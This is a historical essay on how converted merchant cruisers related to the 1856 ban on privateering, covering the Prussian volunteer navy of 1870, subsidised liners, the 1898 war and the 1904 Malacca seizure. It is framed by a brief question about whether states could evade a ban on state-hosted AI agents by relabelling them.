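# Converted merchant cruisers, the 1907 Hague rules and the ban on privateering, with the case of state-hosted AI agents

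## What the 1856 ban covered and what it left lawful

Privateering meant licensing private ships to capture enemy trade in wartime. Seven powers abolished it in the Declaration of Paris of 1856. From 1870 on, states took merchant ships into their navies and sent them out as warships to do much the same work. A state can respond to a ban on one kind of actor by changing the actor's legal status. How far did this deprive the ban on privateering of its effect, and would it do the same to a ban on certain AI agents?

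An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using computers and other tools. A state-hosted AI agent runs within a state's territory with that state's licence or tolerance, but belongs to neither its government nor its forces. If states agreed to ban such agents, a government that wanted to keep one could relabel it as an official asset. Relabelling here means giving a banned private actor official state status so that the ban no longer covers it.

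### One cargo, from capture to payment

On 20 June 1813, during the War of 1812 between the United States and Britain, the American privateer *America*, under John Kehew, captured the merchant ship *St. Lawrence* on its way from Liverpool to the United States. Nearly all of the cargo was British manufactured goods.

A privateer was a privately owned and manned ship with a state licence, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy shipping for profit. *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, says this licence separated privateers from pirates, since both took ships for private gain. The state put no money into the voyage. The owners paid to fit out the ship and hoped to recover the cost from what it captured. The owners of the *Yankee*, another privateer of the same war, supplied guns, powder and medicines and took half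 of the net proceeds, and the ship's company divided the other half.

Before Kehew could sell a captured ship or cargo as lawful prize, a court had to condemn it, that is, find the capture lawful under the laws of war. *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, describes the procedure. The captor sent the merchant ship into port for trial, and a trial had to follow even if military necessity had led the captor to burn or scuttle the ship. If the court found the seizure unjustified, the captors had to return the property if they could and pay damages. A nation's navy and its privateers worked under the same rules.

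The *St. Lawrence* was a slightly awkward prize because the ship was American. It had gone to England after the war began and was returning under a British licence that protected it from British capture. Several American merchants claimed the goods, but the master and the consignees withheld the invoices and letters from the court. The district court in New Hampshire condemned the ship and most of the cargo but spared the goods claimed by the master and one passenger. Both sides appealed. In the Circuit Court, D. New Hampshire's *The St. Lawrence* (October 1813), Justice Joseph Story condemned everything "as good and lawful prize to the captors", because unlicensed trade with the enemy exposed the property to condemnation whoever owned it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The St. Lawrence* upheld most of this in 1814 and added that the evidence would have justified treating the cargo as enemy property.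 The Court postponed its decision on two claims, which it rejected in *The St Lawrence* in February 1815.

The privateers profited because the property went "to the captors". The US government had also claimed the ship and cargo, as forfeit under its import laws, but Story rejected that claim along with the merchants'. The reason appears in another privateering case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Sally* (1814), which treated the Prize Act of June 1812 as a grant from the United States to the captors of everything that commissioned privateers rightfully took. The state had given the property away in advance, and backers funded the cruise because they expected a share of it.

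The U.S. Congress ordinarily required a marshal, the court's officer, to auction condemned prizes within sixty days. Story ordered an early sale of the *St. Lawrence* and its cargo and had the proceeds kept in the public banks at Portsmouth until the appeal was over. In *The St. Lawrence* (Circuit Court, D. New Hampshire, May 1814), he ruled on how to divide the money. The agents who had run the business side of the cruise took their charges and commissions first. The rest went in shares to the owners, officers and crew under the ship's articles, the private contract they had signed before sailing. The articles set aside six shares for the most deserving men. The captain had divided five among the crew and awarded himself the sixth, which Story returned to the general fund.

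The *America* was engaged in commerce raiding, which means attacking an enemy's merchant shipping to damage its trade. Navies did this as well as privateers. Elleman and Paine (2013), in *Commerce Raiding*, a collection of case studies from the US Naval War College, call it a traditional mission of all major navies. In the same war, from February 1813, the US Navy secretary, William Jones, shifted his few warships from single combat with British warships to raiding British trade.

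Later treaties defined a warship as a ship of a state's naval forces, commanded by an officer with the state's commission and crewed under naval discipline. Like a privateer's crew, a warship's crew could bring a captured merchant ship before a prize court and profit from the capture. The United States paid its naval sailors prize money until Congress ended the practice in 1899, according to Michael J. Crawford's *Taking the Moral High Ground* (2015), a history of American policy on privateering. Seizure, trial and even part of the private reward were therefore much alike for warships and privateers, but the ships differed in who owned, manned and commanded them and who paid for their voyages.

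### The first rule, read closely

The Declaration of Paris, formally the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, bans privateering in a single sentence, the first of its four rules: "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."

The sentence bans a class of actor but does not forbid capturing merchant ships, and the rules that follow presuppose such captures. The third rule, for instance, protects neutral goods from capture under an enemy's flag, unless they are contraband (war supplies for the enemy). That protection would have no point if enemy merchant ships were safe from capture. The US secretary of state, William Marcy, noticed the gap and in 1856 proposed an amendment to exempt the private property of a belligerent's citizens from seizure by the other side's "public armed vessels" as well. British resistance helped to defeat it, and the United States never joined the declaration. After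 1856, a French or British naval cruiser could still take an enemy merchant ship, with the enemy goods on board, and bring it in as prize.

The Declaration also does not define "privateering". This is a little odd, since its preamble lists "the uncertainty of the law" as a problem, but the omission probably looked harmless in 1856. Nobody needed a definition to know that the *America* was a privateer. Private people owned and sailed it, a letter of marque authorised it, and captures paid for it. But the *America* had all these features together, and the ban does not specify which of them mattered. Suppose that a navy hires a liner with its civilian crew and puts a naval officer in command, or that volunteers bring their own ship, accept naval discipline for one war, and keep a share of what they take. Each of these ships lacks something that the *America* had, and the text of 1856 does not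 settle whether either is still a privateer.

The Declaration gives just as little detail about what remained lawful. It does not define a warship or specify whether a navy may buy, hire or arm merchant ships, or where and for how long. States did not agree on conditions for converting merchant ships into warships until 1907, when Hague Convention VII set out six. For the half century in between, a government that wanted to use merchant ships as raiders could argue in good faith that it was obeying the ban. The Declaration also sets no penalty for breaking the ban and creates no court or other body to decide whether someone has.

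The last limit is that, under its closing clause, the Declaration binds only states that have joined it or join later, and only in their dealings with one another. A party had therefore made no promise to give up privateers in a war with a state that had not joined. Sources differ on how many joined. Crawford gives forty-five nations that took up the invitation, while lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 65 parties. This limit lost most of its importance as lawyers came to regard the rules as part of general international law, which left the missing definitions as the lasting weakness.

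### What the ban could have been for

Whether converted merchant ships made the ban meaningless depends on its purpose, which the first rule does not state. There are three plausible purposes: ending private profit from war, putting force at sea under state discipline, and protecting trade. Later events served each purpose to a different degree.

Moral critics of privateering objected to private profit. Benjamin Franklin argued in 1782 that removing the prospect of booty would remove an incentive to war. The Massachusetts Peace Society, petitioning Congress in 1820, condemned the man who would "shed blood for no other ends than private gain". If the ban was meant to end such profit, the test for a converted ship is whether its crew draw fixed pay or a share of the captures, and whether its owner gains from them. Marcy replied to the moralists that prize money stirred the same greed in the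 officers and crews of a regular navy. By this measure, the Declaration solved half the problem at best, because it left naval prize money in place.

Discipline was a separate concern. Privateers were under some legal control. During the American Revolution, applicants for a commission had to post a bond, and their commanders sailed under instructions on how to attack. In the *St. Lawrence* case, Story treated the owners as answerable to the government and to strangers for the conduct of the ship and crew. But these controls worked mostly through money and mostly after the event, and no naval officer was on board to enforce them. Critics also worried about what privateersmen would do once the war was over. A peace society in Plainfield, Massachusetts, told Congress that they would go on to piracy and highway robbery. The fear had some basis, because the Latin American wars of independence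 were rapidly increasing both privateering and piracy. If the purpose of the ban was discipline, a merchant ship that passes fully under naval command complies with it.

The ban looks weakest when judged by how well it protected trade. A merchant who loses a cargo loses the same amount whether the captor holds a letter of marque or a naval commission. During the American Civil War, which began within a decade of the Declaration, the Confederate cruiser *Alabama* took sixty-four prizes worth up to six million dollars before a US warship destroyed it in 1864. Spencer Tucker, in his chapter for Elleman and Paine, estimates that more than half of the US merchant fleet left the American flag for good during the war, as owners moved their ships to foreign registers. Neither side was a party to the Declaration, so the *Alabama* did not breach it, but its record is good evidence of how much damage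 a belligerent's own cruisers could do to trade without privateers. The ban left navies free to raid trade from the start, and each merchant ship they armed for raiding increased the threat.

The motives behind the 1856 ban lean towards protecting trade, but they do not settle which purpose should count. Britain and France had already agreed to do without privateers in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. According to Crawford, the British wanted among other things to keep neutral states content and to discourage the Americans from lending ports and sailors to Russian privateers. Jan Martin Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) describes the Declaration as a deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutral traders in return for the abolition of privateering. On his account, American strategy for a war with Britain depended on privateering. Hattendorf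 (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, adds that some saw the ban simply as the end of a barbaric practice, while others saw it as a way to stop smaller nations from doing major damage. President Franklin Pierce had similarly objected in 1854 that abolition favoured states with large navies, which had less need of their merchant ships in a fight. If Lemnitzer is right, British statesmen did want to protect trade, but chiefly their own, and they chose a rule that left the Royal Navy's power to capture enemy merchant ships intact. The rule also left the American merchant fleet in existence. It removed one legal way for a government to send such ships to war, but a government could still give them a naval commission.

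## Volunteer navies and subsidised liners, 1870 to 1898

Prussia, one of the seven powers that had agreed to give up privateers in 1856, went to war with France in July 1870. It led the North German Confederation, whose fleet was modern but small, while France was strong enough at sea to challenge Britain. On 24 July, five days into the war, a Prussian royal decree announced a volunteer naval force, meant to bring German merchant ships into the navy, and invited shipowners and sailors to supply it. France complained that this brought privateering back.

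### The Prussian decree, term by term

The British lawyer A. Pearce Higgins summarises most of the terms in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* (1909). The source for the size of the rewards is Jan Martin Lemnitzer's *‘Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration’* (2014), a chapter of the book on the end of privateering that Hattendorf reviewed.

| Feature | Prussian volunteer ship | Typical of |
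|---|---|---|
| Ship | A private owner offered it for the war | Privateer |
| Crew | Volunteers, whom the owner had to find | Privateer |
| Status of the men | Members of the Confederation's navy until the war ended, sworn to its articles of war | Navy |
| Officers | Naval commissions for the war, with permanent ones promised for good service | Navy |
| Uniform and flag | Naval uniform with badges of rank, and the Confederation's war flag | Navy |
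| Pensions | The same as for regular sailors | Navy |
| Reward | 15,000 to 50,000 thaler for sinking an enemy ship, depending on its size | Partly each |

An enemy captain who stopped one of these ships would have found naval sailors on board, under naval discipline. The private party was the owner, who had supplied the ship and its men.

The reward is the hardest term to classify. Like privateersmen, the Prussian volunteers would have been paid by results. But a successful privateer paid for itself by bringing captured ships home intact for a court to auction. Prussia instead offered premiums for destroying ships, graded by the size of the vessel sunk. A sunk ship could not be sold, so the state would have had to fund the premiums itself.

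Prussia had also renounced most of the captures that a privateer would have wanted. On 19 July the Prussian prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, sent a telegram promising that the king's ships would spare private property at sea "without regard to reciprocity", whether or not France did the same. The wording survives in *Baron Gerolt to Mr. Fish*, a note from the Confederation's envoy in Washington. A decree to the same effect reached the London newspapers. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, reports that Admiral Erskine asked in the Commons on 29 July whether it was authentic. As he described it, Prussia would capture French merchant vessels only in circumstances where a neutral ship could also be captured.

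Under the two decrees, the volunteers' obvious targets were French warships. The scheme would have been a cheap way to threaten a much larger fleet, and the volunteers would hardly have touched French trade. This is very different from what the *America* did in 1813. The French complaint still had some force, though, because Prussia could have changed its policy on merchant ships at any time and would still have had the volunteers.

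### The British answer, and what became of the scheme

France protested to the British government, which consulted its law officers, the Crown's senior legal advisers. They found "substantial differences" between the volunteer navy and the privateering that the Declaration of Paris was meant to suppress, so Britain declined to object.

This opinion carried weight because Britain had the largest merchant fleet to lose and had pressed for the ban. If the British government accepted privately owned ships in a foreign navy, a smaller trading state would have struggled to argue that the Declaration forbade them.

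Lawyers nevertheless disagreed about the Prussian scheme. Sir Travers Twiss, who was Queen's Advocate and therefore one of the law officers in 1870, was on the permissive side, and returned to the subject in an 1884 work on belligerent rights at sea. The English jurist W. E. Hall was more doubtful. He thought a volunteer navy would need a closer connection with the state than Prussia had proposed before one could say, in theory, that it did not evade the Declaration. Neither side rejected volunteer fleets altogether, but they disagreed about how large a role the private owner could keep.

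Higgins, writing a generation later, saw "no doubt" that converted ships counted as regular belligerents if they served under the state's naval authorities and flew its naval flag, with commissioned officers and a uniformed crew that observed the laws of war. The Prussian volunteers would have passed this test, at least on paper. The test does not include ownership or the method of payment, both of which would have mattered to a lawyer who thought the Declaration was aimed at private profit from war.

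No volunteer ship ever served at sea. Higgins writes that Prussia dropped the volunteer navy along with its offer to spare private property, because France would not accept the offer. The diplomatic record makes this hard to accept as a complete explanation. Bismarck's promise of July 1870 did not depend on French agreement, and the Confederation did not revoke it until January 1871. Something else must have kept the volunteers in port during those months.

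The revocation also ended an exemption that the US government had welcomed and that was close to what Marcy had asked for in 1856. The US secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, had already expressed deep regret when Gerolt told him that French warships had captured and burned German vessels in waters under neutral jurisdiction. Gerolt added that Prussia and Austria had both spared private property in their war with Denmark and again when they fought each other, and that only "extraordinary and unforeseen circumstances" had made the Confederation change course.

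Lemnitzer reads the earlier restraint as part of a plan. Prussia and Austria had small navies and hoped to use the wars of the 1860s to set a precedent for reforming maritime law in their favour. French attacks on German trade ended that plan. As Hattendorf summarises the argument, Bismarck came to believe that the French violations entitled him to attack French trade without restriction. He even threatened to leave the Declaration of Paris. Lemnitzer calls the dispute the first serious challenge to the Declaration by a great power and thinks it made later reform almost impossible.

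Bismarck made this threat because of what regular French warships had done. The volunteer navy looked much more like a revival of privateering, but it had led only to a protest and a legal opinion. Any danger to the Declaration in 1871 came from a kind of naval warfare that it still allowed.

### Ships prepared in peacetime

From the late 1870s several governments began preparing merchant ships for war during peacetime. They chose fast ships, influenced their design and paid for the right to call on them. A government that appealed for ships only after war had broken out still had to inspect them, find guns for them and train their crews.

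Russia began its volunteer fleet during the crisis of 1877 and 1878, when war with Britain seemed likely. Its navy was small and it had few merchant ships to convert, so a patriotic association raised money to buy fast steamers that could serve as naval auxiliaries. The British politician and naval writer Lord Brassey traced the fund to Prince Dolgorouki, governor-general of Moscow, who appealed to the patriotism of the city's wealthy merchants. Brassey gave this account in *Mercantile Auxiliaries*, an address to the Institution of Naval Architects shortly after the Spanish-American War.

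The result was the Russian Volunteer Fleet. Private donors paid for the ships and had no claim on any captures. Higgins describes the fleet after the government began to subsidise it. The captain and at least one other officer on each ship held the tsar's commission, and the crew trained for warship duties. In peacetime the ships flew the merchant flag and mostly carried ordinary cargo, though the state often hired them as transports. In war they were to have naval commanders and military discipline.

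This was much closer to a navy than the Prussian scheme had been, but it created a different problem, because a ship with a naval captain and a trained crew looked like any other merchant ship until it changed its flag. Two of the fleet's ships changed their flags in the Red Sea in 1904.

France's mail steamers were to join the regular fleet if war broke out. The state subsidised the companies that ran them, the navy approved the ships' plans before they were built, and naval officers commanded some of them even in peacetime.

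According to Brassey, Britain's first contracts for carrying mail by sea required ships suitable for conversion into armed cruisers. The government dropped the requirement in 1853 on the advice of a committee. In 1877 Sir Nathaniel Barnaby, a leading naval designer, argued that Britain could never build enough cruisers to protect its trade, because nobody could know where in the world an enemy would attack, and he wanted merchant steamers to make up the shortfall. The Admiralty liked the idea, but Lord Inverclyde complained in 1878 that it wanted the use of the ships without paying enough for it, and that owners would not alter expensive vessels just to be put on a list. He proposed a retaining fee. Lilley (2012), in *Operations of the Tenth Cruiser Squadron*, a thesis on the British liners that later blockaded Germany, finds that Parliament debated arming such ships for almost fifty years.

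In 1887 the British government began paying Cunard, White Star, P&O and other companies an annual subsidy as a retaining fee for certain fast ships, which the companies agreed to sell or charter to it at short notice and at a fixed price. According to Higgins, the Admiralty also approved the plans of new ships and could install fittings to speed up their conversion. Half of each crew had to come from the Royal Naval Reserve, a body of merchant seamen who trained for naval service. The United States made similar agreements with American companies in 1892.

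When Brassey spoke, the naval estimates provided £63,000 for the owners of Britain's twenty-nine reserve merchant cruisers, an average of a little over £2,000 a ship. A first-class cruiser had cost just under £250,000 in 1878 and now cost more than three times that, so the Admiralty was keeping its whole reserve list for only around a tenth of the price of one new cruiser.

Brassey thought this far too little and compared Britain's list with those of its rivals. France had thirty-two auxiliaries, the newer ones capable of 17 to 19 knots. It had seven 5.5-inch guns and some smaller quick-firers ready for each ship. Germany had only six ships of the first class, but they included the fastest liners on the Atlantic. The armament prepared for them included eight 5-inch and four 4.7-inch guns, four smaller quick-firers and fourteen machine guns. Russia had twenty-five ships. None of the British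 ships had special protection against gunfire. Brassey was asking for money and had every reason to make foreign fleets look formidable, but even allowing for that, the main naval powers were plainly treating fast liners as part of their strength.

The subsidies were also meant to keep the ships from being sold abroad. Thomas Ismay of the White Star Line told a royal commission that during the Penjdeh crisis of 1885, when Britain and Russia again came close to war, the owners of the White Star steamers between San Francisco and Japan had received tempting offers. If they had accepted, he said, Britain's whole Pacific commerce would have passed to the American flag. Because owners could sell their liners, a government that wanted to use one in wartime had to secure its claim beforehand.

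British speakers usually described the armed liner as a protector of trade. Sir Spencer Robinson, the former head of naval construction, hoped that Atlantic steamers could carry enough guns to beat off similar ships. The French admiral Fournier later saw a newer generation of British liners, among them the *Lucania* and *Campania*, which could hold 22 knots, as future commerce destroyers. Both men were right, because a liner fast enough to catch a raider can also catch a merchant ship. No peacetime inspection would have revealed which use its government intended.

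These agreements removed what the moral critics of privateering had disliked most, because the shipping company's income did not depend on seizing cargo. The company received its subsidy every year, in peace and in war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Maritime Security* nevertheless calls the naval auxiliary a parallel to the earlier privateer, since civilian owners ran such ships at a profit in peacetime and kept them available for combat. The comparison holds for ownership, but the auxiliaries' profit came from passengers and freight.

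### The war of 1898

The Spanish-American War was the first real test of the new arrangements, although neither country had joined the Declaration of Paris, so each was legally free to license privateers against the other. On 25 April 1898, the day the United States declared war, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Spain to Use Privateers."

The US government had just announced that it would not use privateers. Spain, in an article of its decree of April 1898 reprinted in the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Documents*, maintained its right to issue letters of marque, which it had expressly reserved in 1857 when France asked it to join the Declaration of Paris. "For the present", however, it would organise "auxiliary cruisers of the navy" from Spanish merchant ships, subject to naval law and jurisdiction. Another article threatened to treat the officers of a ship that committed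 acts of war against Spain as pirates if the ship was not American or if a third or more of its crew came from outside the United States. Spain evidently worried that foreigners might join the American side.

According to Wagner's essay on why neither Spain nor the United States used privateers in 1898, Spain used its reserved right to license them as a threat. On 24 April the Spanish foreign minister, Pío Gullón, told his ambassadors to explain in confidence that Spain would not license privateers for now, unless the neutral powers failed to observe strict neutrality. Wagner thinks the message was aimed mainly at Britain, which sympathised with the Americans and depended on American wheat and cotton. Spanish agents in British Columbia also spread rumours of a privateer near the route of the Yukon gold trade. No such ship sailed, and Spain issued no letters of marque during the war.

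The United States, meanwhile, used merchant ships on a large scale. In March Congress had voted fifty million dollars for national defence. The Navy Department drew almost thirty million of this and used the fund to buy ships for an auxiliary fleet. It also borrowed ships, the best known of which were four transatlantic steamers of the International Navigation Company, usually called the American Line ships: the *St. Louis*, the *St. Paul*, the *Harvard* and the *Yale*. They could make 21 knots, faster than nearly all the navy's large warships. The two biggest displaced 14,910 tons.

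Naval officers took command of the four liners, but according to Wagner the company's ordinary crews continued to run them. Captain Goodrich of the *St. Louis* explained in a lecture after the war that the navy kept the crews because they already understood the engines, and because it was short of men and would otherwise have had to fill the ships with volunteers.

The liners spent most of the war on work other than commerce raiding. They searched the Caribbean for the Spanish squadron under Admiral Cervera, and the *Harvard* reported it off Martinique on 11 May. The *St. Louis* cut telegraph cables, drove off a Spanish gunboat and helped land the American army in Cuba. But the auxiliary cruisers also captured Spanish vessels, and their officers and civilian crews received prize money. After the war the navy returned the four liners to the company.

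Severo Gómez Núñez, a Spanish artillery captain who observed the war, wrote of the American auxiliaries that "There can be no doubt as to this system being privateering". His case was stronger than France's in 1870. The *St. Louis* was a private ship with a private crew that shared in the proceeds of captures, whereas the Prussian volunteers would have sworn to the articles of war and worn uniform. But a US naval captain commanded the *St. Louis* and took his orders from the navy, and the company had not fitted it out to profit from captures. Because the United States was not a party to the Declaration, whether this was privateering had no legal consequence.

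Wagner's description may make the case look stronger than it was. He writes as if all four liners kept their private crews throughout the war. But he also quotes Goodrich, who had heard from the company's port captain that the *St. Louis* was "the only one which did not adopt navy enlistments, and routine". If that is correct, men on the other three ships enlisted in the navy at some point, and Gómez Núñez's charge fits the *St. Louis* much better than the others. Goodrich was proud that the *St. Louis* had kept its private crew. The port captain had told him that it did more work than its sister ships, cost less to run and came back in better order, but the port captain worked for the company and was not a neutral judge of its crew.

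A crew like that of the *St. Louis* mattered more after 1907, when Hague Convention VII made military discipline a condition of warship status.

### Evasion or obsolescence

Merchant ships with naval commanders may have replaced privateers because states had promised to give up a useful weapon and found a way to keep it under a different name. Another explanation is that privateering was already in decline. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo argued in 2007 that steam and professional navies had made privateers obsolete. If he is right, governments gave up little by banning them and had little to gain by reviving them in another form.

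The French protest and the remark by Gómez Núñez support the view that converted merchant ships were a way to evade the ban on privateering. The Spanish decree also supports it, because the government held back letters of marque and offered auxiliary cruisers in the same sentence. Spanish ministers clearly saw the two as alternatives.

But the dates do not fit well with the theory that states used converted merchant ships to get round the ban on privateering. The British mail contracts required convertible ships before 1853, when Britain could still license privateers, so that requirement cannot have been designed to evade the ban. Spain and the United States had never accepted the ban and had no need to evade it, yet both chose naval auxiliaries in 1898. Even Prussia, the best candidate, combined its volunteer navy with a promise to leave French merchant ships alone, which a state trying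 to bring back privateering by stealth would not have done.

The view that privateering had become obsolete is better supported, although its proponents often conflate several arguments. One argument concerns the ships. The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research organisation, points out that steam tied raiders to ports, where they had to refuel and could be recognised, while the telegraph spread news of their movements. Cervera took a similar view in March 1898, when he told the Spanish navy minister that the character of modern vessels made privateering "almost impossible".

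Wagner sets out to refute Cervera, and on the narrow point he succeeds. The *St. Louis* spent six weeks at sea without coaling. Civilians could run modern ships in wartime, even those who were not professional seamen. The US Navy also used the Naval Militia, a force of part-time volunteers, many of them educated professional men. On ships such as the *Yankee* and the *Yosemite*, they made up the entire crew apart from the captain and navigating officers. The captain of the *Yosemite* locked up twenty-eight of his men for alleged drunkenness, and an officer called the Maine contingent wholly unfit for a government vessel. The captain of the *Yankee* found his men ignorant of daily life on a warship but willing, and "fairly efficient" after some weeks. Wagner concludes that they would have done about as well as the privateersmen of the eighteenth century.

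This evidence cannot show whether anyone would have paid for a privateer in 1898, because the state funded the American auxiliaries and supplied their commanders. A privateer's investors would have had to risk a fast steamer, buy its coal and find somewhere to sell what it caught. The prospects for such sales had been bad since the American Civil War. The Confederacy began to accept applications for letters of marque in April 1861, within days of the first fighting, but the European powers declared neutrality and closed their ports to the sale of prizes. Confederate privateers could then do little business outside southern waters, and by 1862 most had disappeared. Sea History (1991) likewise dates the effective end of privateering to the 1860s. The privateers failed because they lost their market, partly as a result of Europe turning against privateering in 1856, and not because of steam.

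*The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* offers another explanation, that American privateering fell into disuse after the federal government made it hard to monitor privateers' performance. This might account for some of the American decline, but it cannot explain why Spain, under a different government with different rules, also issued no letters of marque.

The strongest argument that privateering had become obsolete comes from the professional navies. The US Navy had opened its War College in 1884 and was building a battle fleet under the influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian who taught that a nation destroys enemy trade by controlling the sea rather than by picking off single ships. From 1894 onwards, its officers drew up plans for a war with Spain. Wagner finds no American privateers in these plans, though they regularly called for merchant ships. In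 his 1896 plan, Lieutenant William Kimball asked for fifty auxiliary cruisers and assumed that Spain would be the side to send out privateers. The planners were willing to use private ships, but they needed ships that would go where an admiral sent them, whether to watch a harbour or to carry troops, and a privateer's owners could make no money from either task.

A weak navy might have welcomed privateers as a supplement even if a strong one had no use for them. Spain was the weaker side in 1898 and had kept its right to license them for over forty years. Wagner attributes its restraint largely to diplomacy. Spain needed a European ally and was presenting itself as the law-abiding victim of American aggression, which would have been difficult with privateers at sea. The Americans wanted to keep Europe neutral and knew that European merchants feared privateers. This account of the motives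 seems right to me only if we take the Spanish correspondence at face value, and Gullón wrote his letters to persuade.

The ban therefore had some effect even on states that had not joined it. Issuing letters of marque would lose a state foreign goodwill, and the ban helped to close the ports where privateers might have sold their prizes. Naval commissions did not bring the same loss of goodwill. Spain could put a merchant ship under naval jurisdiction without alarming the governments whose help it wanted, and it did so under the decree of 1898 while reserving the right to issue letters of marque.

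## The Russian cruisers of 1904 and the seizure of the Malacca

Russia was at war with Japan from February 1904. That summer it sent two steamers of its Volunteer Fleet, the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, to stop neutral ships from carrying war supplies to Japan. Under the law of the time, a warship could stop a neutral merchant ship and search it for contraband, but a merchant ship could not, even if its government had armed it. The legality of the cruise therefore depended on whether the two steamers were warships, and they had left home as merchant ships.

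### From the Black Sea to the Red Sea

The *Smolensk* could serve as either a merchant ship or a cruiser. Tyne Built Ships, a register of vessels from the yards around Newcastle, lists cabins for eighty-six passengers and room for 1,560 troops or emigrants. The builders also fitted ammunition magazines and mountings for sixteen guns. The ship had a crew of 174 as a merchant ship and 470 as a cruiser, including 240 to man captured ships.

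Both steamers were in the Black Sea, and the only way out was through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, which European treaties closed to warships. Early in July they passed through the Turkish straits under the merchant flag, supposedly taking coal and coastal guns to Vladivostok, and they kept that flag through the Suez Canal. According to *Capture at Sea*, a 1914 newspaper article, they hoisted the naval ensign when they reached the Red Sea. Their crews mounted the guns and painted the hulls black. Navypedia's *armed merchant cruisers of Russian-Japanese war 1904* lists seven 120 mm guns for the *Peterburg* and eight for the *Smolensk*, plus lighter guns on both.

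On 13 July the *Peterburg* stopped the *Malacca*, a British P&O liner on its way to the Far East. Its captain claimed that he was two and a half miles from land and so in territorial waters, according to the Manawatu Herald's *The Latest* (1904). The *Malacca* was carrying about 4,000 tons of mixed cargo. Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Lords that twenty-three tons of it were British government munitions for the dockyards at Hong Kong and Singapore. The Spectator (1904) had put the figure at about forty. Russia maintained that the ship was also carrying munitions for Japan.

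Two days later the *Smolensk* stopped a German mail steamer, the *Prinz Heinrich*, and took all the mail for Japan. The two cruisers stopped eighteen ships in July and sent several off under Russian crews, including the *Malacca*'s sister ship, the *Formosa*.

The *Malacca* reached Suez on 19 July, according to P&O Heritage's *Malacca (1892)* (2008), the owners' record of the ship. The Russians put the passengers and crew ashore, except for the chief officer and two petty officers, raised their own flag and announced that they were taking the ship to Libau, a Russian port on the Baltic. It left Suez on 21 July. If it had reached Libau, a Russian prize court would have decided what happened to it.

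### What Britain objected to

On 18 July General Laurie, a member of Parliament, asked the government about the *Peterburg*. He wanted to know whether the same ship could fly the commercial flag at one time and claim the authority of a warship at another. He also asked whether the change could take place on the high seas, or whether a warship had to receive its commission in a port of its own country. Hansard records that the government asked him to postpone the question because its information was incomplete.

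The newspapers tended to treat the British complaints as one, although the complaints rested on different rules. One complaint was that the ships had passed through the Straits posing as merchant ships. This relied on the 1871 Treaty of London and the 1856 Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War and is separate from the Declaration of Paris. Russia might have had a special arrangement with Turkey for its Volunteer ships, but Earl Percy, a Foreign Office minister, said in an answer printed in Hansard that he knew of none since 1872.

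Laurie's question about the home port raised the wider complaint that converting a merchant ship into a warship on the high seas was unlawful in itself. If so, a ship that had never been near the Dardanelles could also commit the offence. The treaties on the Straits did not deal with conversion at sea, and governments argued about it at The Hague in 1907.

The seizure itself also drew objections. A vessel of doubtful status had taken a neutral ship, perhaps in territorial waters, and part of the cargo belonged to a neutral government. The objections about the waters and the cargo would have applied equally to a regular Russian cruiser.

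Britain objected mainly to the ships' passage through the Straits. In a debate on 28 July, reported in Hansard, Lansdowne argued that if the *Peterburg* was a warship when it passed the Dardanelles, it had broken "the law of Europe". If it was a peaceful vessel then, it was "intolerable" that it should be harrying neutral trade as a warship so soon afterwards. He called the ownership of the munitions a subsidiary point. The prime minister, Arthur Balfour, went further in August, saying that the objection was due "entirely" to the way these ships had come out of the Black Sea.

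The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. Lansdowne had treaties to support the first, but for the second he had only the word "intolerable", and Russia could have replied that the ships were merchant steamers in the Dardanelles and warships by the time they reached the Red Sea. The argument also worked only against ships from the Black Sea. If the *Peterburg* had sailed from the Baltic, Lansdowne would have had to say whether conversion at sea was lawful, and he told the Lords that the status of the Volunteer ships was a question of principle still to be considered.

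According to The Spectator, the Russian press answered that recent custom had permitted the breach of the treaty. The Spectator replied that custom was no defence when the breach involved an attack on another power's rights.

The ban on privateering played little part in the dispute, although Russia and Britain had both been original parties to the Declaration of Paris. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 26 July 1904* (1904) lists a question about privateering and the status of the Volunteer Fleet, but Lansdowne and Balfour did not rely on the ban when they explained the protest to Parliament. A charge of privateering would have been awkward for Britain, because its law officers had accepted the Prussian volunteer navy in 1870 and it had agreements with its own shipping companies to convert their liners. The charge was also weak on the facts, because the donors who had paid for the Volunteer Fleet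 had no claim on the *Malacca*.

### The bargain over the Malacca

The *Malacca* reached Algiers, a neutral French port, on 27 July, and the Russians, who had come under considerable pressure, released it that night. The Taranaki Daily News' *The Malacca Incident* (1904) repeated a claim that a British admiral was placing cruisers to intercept the ship before Gibraltar. A cable in the Feilding Star's *The Malacca Incident* (1904) said that the Russian foreign minister, Count Lamsdorff, was powerfully impressed when Britain sent warships to Alexandria. Lamsdorff insisted on release after the government had consulted Professor Martens, a Russian jurist connected with the arbitration court at The Hague.

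According to the same report, whoever ordered the cruise had apparently not thought about the legal status of the ships. This is newspaper gossip, but it fits a broader argument in Rollins's *Russian Commerce Raiders in the Red Sea and Indian Ocean, 1904* (1994), which blames Russia's misfortunes in the war partly on its leaders' failure to coordinate foreign, military and naval policy.

Balfour described the settlement to the Commons on 8 August, in a statement printed in Hansard. Russia gave up its plans to take the *Malacca* to a Russian port, examine the cargo and try the ship before a prize court. Instead the ship would go to a neutral port and be free to leave after "a purely formal examination". The *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk* would stop acting as cruisers.

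Balfour called the arrangement for the *Malacca* a compromise, but he also explained why neither side's legal position allowed for one. If Russia was right about the status of its ships, the captors could have taken the *Malacca* home for trial, and if Britain was right, they had no justification for taking it at all. The governments agreed on what would happen to the *Malacca* but left the status of the *Peterburg* undecided.

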